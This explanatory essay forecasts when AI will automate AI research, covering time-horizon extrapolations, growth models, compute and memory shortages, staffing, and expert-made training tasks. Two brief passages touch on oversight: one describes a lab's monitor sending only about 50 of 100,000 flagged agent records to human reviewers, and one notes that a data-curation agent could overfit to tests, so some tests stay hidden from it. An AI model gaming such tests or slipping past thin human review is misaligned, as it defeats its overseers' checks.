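The first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a laboratory's entire coding staff. After that, better coding helps less and less because experiments have to wait for chips. Most of any further acceleration has to come from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. The second milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the taste of the best human researcher and makes the human research staff unnecessary. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips.

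The date of the first milestone depended mostly on an extrapolation of METR's time horizons, which measure how long a person would need for the coding tasks that an AI can complete. The developers had to guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need and whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially. Kwa found that changing one parameter for this growth could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049. Eli Lifland, one of the developers, got a median of late 2030 with his settings, but he moved his own forecast later, to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages.

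His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo expected the milestone sooner. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the project gave most weight to a new starting point, coding uplift. A simple version of the calculation assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of a programmer's speed that is due to AI, grows exponentially:

uplift = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

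Here u is today's uplift, t is the number of months from now and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo put u at 2 and d at 5, and assumed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. This method replaces a guess about time horizons with a guess about uplift. Uplift is easier to interpret but, as the trials and surveys show, hard to measure.

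### Kwa's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa reduced them to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). His model starts with research output:

R = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ

Research output depends on human labour and compute, and the exponent α gives the returns to labour. Kwa's ranges for January 2026 are 25% to 50% for the share of research and development tasks that AI can do, and roughly 0.1 to 0.35 for α. If AI can do 37.5% of the tasks and α is 0.2, AI makes labour 1.6 times as productive but raises research output by only about 10%.

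Research output then improves software efficiency S through Jones's equation, with R in place of R^λ because it already includes the exponents.

Better software and more compute, in turn, raise the share of tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / [1 + (E/(C × S))^v]

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly that share rises as effective compute grows. If 1/v is 3, effective compute has to rise about 20-fold to take the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 73%, and about a million-fold to take it from 50% to 99%.

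The median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and a rough calculation shows why. Kwa starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year. At that constant rate, with 1/v equal to 3, automation would rise from 37.5% to 99% in about six years, around the start of 2032. In the full model, AI's contribution speeds this up, while new ideas becoming harder to find and slower growth in compute and staff after 2029 slow it down.

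The result depends most on v and on the β in Jones's equation. A laboratory reaches 99% automation later if each step of automation needs a larger gain in capability (v) or if ideas get harder to find more quickly (β). Labour's share of the exponents has little effect, because automation and investment make both labour and compute grow fast.

Kwa is deliberately cautious in assuming that AI never automates everything, that extra work on one task can't replace work on another, and that research taste has no separate role. The AI Futures Model allows full automation of coding and adds gains from taste, so it can produce much faster progress at the end. Kwa's Cobb-Douglas formula for labour and compute, however, favours faster progress because it removes the ceiling on what extra labour can achieve.

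### Evidence that progress has sped up

In November 2026 the forecasters got their best evidence so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Ben Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

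The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that ratio.

Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research had also been rising. In April the company said the acceleration was "well short of" a doubling. In August it said publicly that the acceleration had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

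A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Progress comes from training compute as well as software, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to speed up more than twofold. Cotra guesses two- to threefold, after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.
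2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping it going takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount by now.

Anthropic staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's result. Under the 1/(1 − f) rule, where f is the share of work automated, a tenfold speed-up would require 90% automation. That is hard to reconcile with an index in which Claude leads only 26% of the work, unless its help with the rest also saves a lot of time.

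There is another reason to be cautious about the first step. Suppose software had been improving tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, and training compute had been growing fivefold. For effective compute to grow twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, while training compute kept growing at the same rate, software would have to improve about 500-fold a year. The top of Ho's range is 50-fold. So either software is now improving far faster than Ho estimates, or the benchmark score now rises more for a given increase in effective compute, perhaps because post-training concentrates on similar tasks.

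### The November 2026 forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's findings to mean that AI alone now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. (Greenblatt's 1.7 was for labour, not overall progress.) In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

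They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

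The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their estimates could be too slow. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they depend heavily on one company's recent figures, and two of them use ratings by that company's staff or model.

The fourth method is the most questionable. If a model assigned less than a 4% chance to what seems to have happened, the model may be wrong, and selecting its rare fast runs does not correct it. In the median selected run, AI systems already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, an assumption that needs separate evidence. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later. They looked for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

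METR's headline estimate is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check why METR attributes so much of the acceleration to AI. AI also improves most easily on well-defined tasks, and progress on ordinary work may be slower.

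Some of the acceleration might have been a single jump. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos was released, followed by a return to the old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much less convincing, because their scores continue the faster trend.

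These objections weaken the case for the dates more than the case for the acceleration. A speed-up of 1.4 would still exceed the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year. But for AI to fully replace human researchers in 2027, it would have to take over the remaining tasks about as easily as it did the earlier ones.

### Which human work stays scarce?

People have long suggested research taste as the bottleneck that would remain when AI does part of the work. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was mostly speeding up engineering, with less effect on research judgement. An engineer who responded to Kwa's analysis described a similar pattern in product work, where the team could test many more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

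Taste may not stay scarce for long, though. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests this skill, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on problems with checkable answers. AI systems are likely to improve sooner at choosing between two experiments that will finish tomorrow than at choosing a line of research that may take a year to produce results, because the first kind of choice is easier to test and train.

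Human judgement about whether to trust AI's work is already scarce. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week for a closer look, but sends only the 50 or so most urgent to people. If agents do ten times as much work, human reviewers will see a smaller share of it unless the company adds many more reviewers. Using more AI to check the work saves reviewers' time, but people still have to decide how far to trust the AI that does the checking.

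Data from real workplaces may stay scarce for a different reason. AI can write more simulated cases, but it can't give a laboratory permission to see a law firm's files or make a two-year dispute finish sooner. AI can also interview experts and draft rubrics from their answers, which would let them produce more in each hour. The number of cases with known outcomes would then limit progress more than the number of experts.

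### Can AI take over data curation?

Curation of web text looks much easier to automate, because a curator can test a filter by training a small model on the text it keeps. An AI agent could run the whole cycle of choosing seeds, filtering and testing. The short test that Wang and colleagues devised for Ultra-FineWeb takes 110 chip-hours per trial, or $220 at $2 per chip-hour. A thousand trials would cost $220,000, less than a fifth of what Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year.

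Intuition also gives people little advantage here. For example, Reddit posts worked surprisingly well as seeds. Language models already rate and rewrite pages, so much of the remaining work is choosing what to try next and interpreting the scores.

An agent running thousands of trials could find text that improves test results and little else. The text Mizrahi and colleagues matched to benchmarks already had this weakness. People would still have to decide what the model is for and keep some tests hidden from the agent. The best share of text to keep grows with the compute budget, so the agent would also need some larger trials, which are expensive whoever runs them.

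Automation would therefore save more labour than it would add capability. The web contains a limited amount of good text, and a faster search for the best filter would find that text sooner but not add to it. The supply of post-training tasks isn't fixed, but they are harder to check outside subjects like mathematics and code. If an agent trains a small model on a thousand new legal tasks, for example, the model's score can rise even if the rubrics reward the wrong advice.

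## What do these inputs imply for forecasts of what investment buys?

Investment in an AI laboratory pays for chips, staff and data, which cannot all grow at the same speed. A forecaster who knows how much a laboratory will spend still has to estimate what the money will buy, when the purchases will arrive and how much each will add to progress. In recent years these inputs have all grown quickly together, so there is little evidence about what happens when growth in one slows.

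### What a billion dollars buys

With another $1 billion, a laboratory could buy about 33,000 H100 chips at about $30,000 each, the benchmark *GATE* uses. At full speed, the chips could do about 10²⁷ operations a year, but real training achieves perhaps a third of that, and large clusters also need buildings, power and networking. The same money could instead employ about 830 people for a year at $1.2 million each, roughly what Anthropic spends per employee, or buy a million expert-made tasks at $1,000 each.

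Some of these purchases last longer than others. The laboratory has to pay salaries again each year, while chips lose about 30% of their usefulness a year through wear and obsolescence. Training tasks stop being useful once models can easily solve them.

Training and experiments use the same chips, so a laboratory can speed up one by slowing the other. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that laboratories could give training a larger share of their compute and so keep multiplying training compute by five each year for another year or two, even if their total compute grew more slowly. That would leave fewer chips for testing ideas, so methods would improve more slowly.

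| Input | What $1 billion buys | Recent growth | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and experiment compute | 33,000 H100 chips, without buildings or power | About 4× a year at OpenAI, 3× worldwide | Memory chips, data centres, chip factories |
| Staff | 830 people for a year | 1.6× to 2.3× a year at OpenAI | Hiring, training newcomers, duplicated work |
| Expert-made tasks | A million tasks | No reliable figures | Experts' time, reviewing, scarce specialities |

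### How fast can each input grow?

The leading laboratories have increased their compute faster than the world builds it because they started with a small share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies with a 20% share quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow no faster than the world's supply. Continuing to quadruple their compute each year would require worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres, which is already close to $1 trillion, to more than double every year.

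Money can't immediately increase the supply of chips. An AI chip combines a processor with fast memory in an advanced package. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. They could outbid phone makers for processors, but more memory and packaging required new production lines. Packaging was the main constraint until early 2025, when memory replaced it, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, Herbst (2026) reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, doesn't expect supply to meet demand before late 2028. Processors may also become a constraint. In *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*,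 Wang (2026) reports that the chairman of TSMC, which makes most advanced processors, said in June that demand had exceeded what the company could supply.

In a shortage, part of any extra spending goes into higher prices. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. A laboratory whose budget rises by 50% while prices rise by 30% gets only about 15% more compute.

Larger orders also take longer to fill. Edelman and Ho estimate that a company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting, and investors want to see returns before they fund the next increase. On past trends OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute by about 2030, but with these delays Edelman and Ho expect it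 around 2035. OpenAI had not slowed by 2026, when it planned to triple its compute spending, probably because it could still take a larger share of existing supply. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the growth of the past six years would then take 20 to 25 years.

Staff numbers have grown more slowly than compute. Ho and Whitfill put the growth of OpenAI's staff at about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, while *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses 1.6-fold. In a company that doubles its staff every year, at least half the employees have been there for less than a year, and the rest have to train them. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) assumed that human labour in software research would grow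 by only 20% to 25% a year, though that figure is for the whole field, not one company.

Experts' working hours have grown too, but nobody publishes a consistent record. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a company that builds training environments gives its own figure of 2.5 million hours of expert work in a single quarter. That equals about 5,000 full-time workers, or enough time for 250,000 tasks at ten hours each. Supply varies by field. A developer can find thousands of people who know spreadsheets but may have to compete with hospitals for a few specialists in a rare disease.

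### A growth account

A growth account shows how much each input adds to the total. Kwa's model for METR multiplies labour and compute, each raised to an exponent, to get research output. With an exponent of 0.2 for labour and 0.7 for compute, which are within its ranges, yearly growth in research output is:

(growth in labour)^0.2 × (growth in compute)^0.7

Kwa assumes that labour doubles and compute grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029. Each year, labour multiplies research output by 2^0.2, or 1.15, and compute multiplies it by 2.6^0.7, or 1.95, so output grows 2.24-fold. If the laboratory stops hiring, output grows 1.95-fold a year, and if it stops adding compute instead, output grows only 1.15-fold.

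Kwa calls the parameters "basically educated guesses". Labour's share of the two exponents ranges from 12% to 35%, and their sum from 0.8 to 1. The table tries the extremes of both ranges, and adds a case outside them in which labour and compute matter equally:

| Labour exponent | Compute exponent | Both grow | Labour frozen | Compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.24× | 1.95× | 1.15× |
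| 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.09× | 1.95× | 1.07× |
| 0.28 | 0.52 | 2.00× | 1.64× | 1.21× |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.52× | 2.32× | 1.09× |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 2.37× | 1.86× | 1.27× |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.28× | 1.61× | 1.41× |

Software efficiency and research output grow at different rates because ideas get harder to find. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of software efficiency eventually settles at the growth rate of research output divided by β. If β is 0.5, which is within Kwa's range, software improves about fivefold a year when labour and compute both grow. This slows to 3.8-fold if labour is frozen and 1.3-fold if compute is frozen. The slowdown takes a few years, because software keeps improving at nearly its old rate when a freeze begins.

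Freezing compute slows progress further because it also stops training runs from growing. When labour and compute both grow, effective compute rises 13-fold a year (2.6 × 5), compared with about 10-fold if labour is frozen and only 1.3-fold if compute is frozen. On a logarithmic scale, staff growth accounts for about 11% of the normal growth in effective compute, experiments for 52% and larger training runs for 37%.

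The 11% for staff measures the contribution of growth in their number, and it doesn't imply that a laboratory could do without researchers. It is small because doubling the staff falls far short of doubling output. Kwa's full model also multiplies human labour as AI takes over tasks, so freezing the number of employees would not freeze the amount of labour. The account leaves out data, so it attributes any gain from data to labour and compute.

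### Why past trends fit several models

Two rows of the table show why a good fit to past progress is a poor test of a model. Research output grows 2.24-fold a year with exponents of 0.2 for staff and 0.7 for compute, and 2.28-fold with 0.5 for both. No existing measurement of AI progress could detect a difference that small. But if compute stopped growing for five years while staff kept doubling every year, research output would double with a staff exponent of 0.2 and rise almost sixfold with one of 0.5.

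Statisticians can separate the effects of two inputs only if the inputs sometimes move differently, and the inputs to AI progress have mostly risen together, a problem called collinearity. The same investors pay for chips, researchers and training tasks, and a successful model attracts money for all three.

The inputs also affect each other. Epoch AI argues that better methods increase spending on compute because they make large training runs more worthwhile and AI services cheaper to sell. Over the period it examined, spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold even as methods became much more efficient. A statistical model that treats compute as independent of methods may therefore attribute to compute an improvement that researchers made and that led a company to buy more chips.

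If the memory shortage slows compute growth at some laboratories while they continue to hire, comparing them with laboratories that secured their chips earlier would give some evidence about the effect of each input. The evidence would be imperfect because companies with long-term chip contracts may also have better researchers, and the amount of work AI does is changing at the same time.

### Slower compute and the length of tasks

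Whitfill, Snodin and Becker worked out how a compute slowdown would affect METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, extrapolated this trend and projected that the horizon would reach one month in about 2029.

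The three researchers make these assumptions:

- The time horizon depends only on effective training compute, and the same percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens it by the same percentage.
- Progress in methods depends on experiment compute, with no separate effect from researchers.
- Training and experiment compute remain fixed shares of the total.

These assumptions give:

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth in compute

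All growth rates here are continuous. The constant γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. The researchers estimate it at about 0.45. The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and r, the returns to research effort, represents better methods found through more experiments. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

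To check the first assumption, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where methods and data hardly vary. A single value of γ explained about 91% of the variation in horizons within the families, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model balanced size and data. The largest models did slightly worse than the straight line predicted. Two families are a small sample, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

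The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that level later, so more of the growth happens after the slowdown begins. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

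Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding researchers to the equation. If staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. For this calculation, they gave labour a weight of 0.67 and cited Ho and Whitfill, who had given about that weight to compute. Swapping the weights would bring the result closer to 50%.

AI labour is a more serious problem for the forecast. The researchers say their model applies only while compute, not labour, limits research. METR's later finding that AI accounts for most of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic suggests that extra labour already matters, so the true delays may be shorter. The paper that introduced time horizons also predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend only "somewhat", because more investment in algorithms would partly compensate. But if extra AI workers have to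 wait for experiments, compute still matters greatly, and the forecast shows how long the delays could be.

### From investment to capability in two larger models

Davidson's takeoff model and *GATE* both trace how investment affects the share of human work that AI can do.

Davidson calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, operations per dollar and dollars spent. Human researchers affect the first two factors. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces roughly 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, and each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces roughly five doublings of operations per dollar. If cumulative software research grows by 25% a year, software efficiency improves by about 31% a year. In the model, spending speeds up once AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, because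 investors then see how valuable AI is.

In Davidson's model, AI gradually takes over research tasks, while a shortage of experiment compute can slow software progress. Davidson guesses that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as one that can do 20% of them. With his best-guess settings, crossing that gap takes about 12 years if people do all the research and 5 if AI helps. Labour and experiment compute are separate inputs, so a user can test what happens if one of them grows more slowly. The model does not include data or training environments.

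*GATE* models human inputs in less detail. In its model, a planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. Software improves according to an equation like Jones's, with total research spending in place of the number of researchers. A dollar spent on a researcher's salary therefore has the same effect as a dollar spent on an experiment, and a user can't simulate a hiring freeze while experiments continue. Users who think people are the bottleneck can lower the exponent on research spending.

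*GATE* accounts for the difficulty of expanding quickly by raising the cost per unit of new compute with the speed of the expansion. With illustrative settings (an adjustment parameter of 1 and an exponent of 3), doubling the existing stock at once costs 2.3 times the normal price per unit, and tripling it costs 4.3 times as much. Even so, the optimal AI investment today under the model is $25 trillion, a result that Edelman and Ho call dubious because real investors are unsure of the returns. Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts and warns that the exact numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

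Astral Codex Ten reports a review by John Crox that compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Davidson and Cotra had been nearly right about spending and chip prices. But effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, mostly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year rather than 30%. With the newer figures, Davidson's model predicts AI that can do all cognitive tasks in 2030 instead of 2043. The largest error was therefore in algorithmic progress, which depends on human work and also includes any unmeasured gains from better data.

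### Can developers buy progress one field at a time?

If developers must pay experts to teach models each kind of work separately, the pace of progress depends on how quickly they can do this across the economy. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this need is a bad sign for progress. Companies now build environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

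The opposing view is that the method works whether or not it resembles human learning. A developer can look for valuable skills that its model lacks, build tasks for them, add the tasks to the next training run and repeat, with AI doing more of the work each time. Skills may also transfer between fields. Barber and Denain quote Andrej Karpathy's view that training on many kinds of checkable tasks leads models to develop reasoning-like strategies spontaneously.

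Time is a stronger objection to this plan than cost. Covering 1,000 occupations with 10,000 tasks each, at $1,000 a task, would cost $10 billion, about what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At ten hours a task, the work would take 100 million expert hours, or ten years at the rate the environment company reports. Several such companies could share the work, and if AI drafted the tasks and experts needed only an hour for each, one company could finish in a year. The result would then depend on whether experts can catch the mistakes in an hour, and mistakes have been common even in carefully reviewed tasks.

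Recent progress counts against the claim that post-training is slow. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. But we can't tell from this history how much the tasks contributed and how much the compute did. Much of the improvement in early reasoning models was also in mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check.

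The evidence on transfer mostly favours the sceptics. Developers can easily inflate a model's score on tasks like those it practised, so *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* recommends comparing that score with the model's score on human-made tasks it never trained on. In the customer-support experiment by Mehta and colleagues, gains carried over to outside tests of related skills, but nobody has shown comparable gains in distant professions. Claude Opus 5.5 still misses at least one criterion in most attempts at the DAYJOB finance tasks, which developers are not supposed to train on.

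Better environments may also only keep progress on its existing trend. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that a rapid improvement in their quality is unlikely to push progress above that trend. Progress at Anthropic has since risen above the trend, but METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If that help included building environments, better environments could still explain part of the acceleration.

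How much this dispute matters depends on the forecast. Weak transfer would delay AI that can do most jobs, because such AI needs skills from many fields. AI that can do AI research needs skills mainly from one field, for which laboratories have plenty of code, automatic checks and their own staff as experts. Patel's two alternatives leave out the possibility that field-by-field training first produces a good AI researcher, which then finds better ways for models to learn. This is a realistic possibility because the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads has risen quickly.

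### What a forecaster should report

A single date or growth rate hides most of the assumptions that would matter if investment changed. A forecast that others can use would include:

- Separate growth paths for training compute, experiment compute, human staff, AI labour and expert-made data. Each needs a physical quantity, such as operations or hours, as well as a cost, because a shortage can raise spending without raising the quantity.
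- The assumed ease of replacing one input with another, and the range of conditions in which anyone has tested it.
- The result with each input frozen in turn while the others keep growing, for one year and for five.

The five-year result is needed because how easily labour substitutes for compute makes little difference in the first year. Suppose labour doubles every year and compute stays fixed. With exponents of 0.2 for labour and 0.7 for compute, research output rises by 15% in the first year and doubles in five years. If labour and compute are complements with a ρ of −0.4 and the same starting weights, output rises by 13% in the first year but only by about 50% in five years.

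No current model can calculate the effect of freezing data, but a forecaster can still give a range. If data contributes nothing to software progress, the rate of progress stays the same. In the earlier example, where data contributed half, the rate fell from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year. If a shortage of new tasks also makes better methods less useful, the rate falls further.
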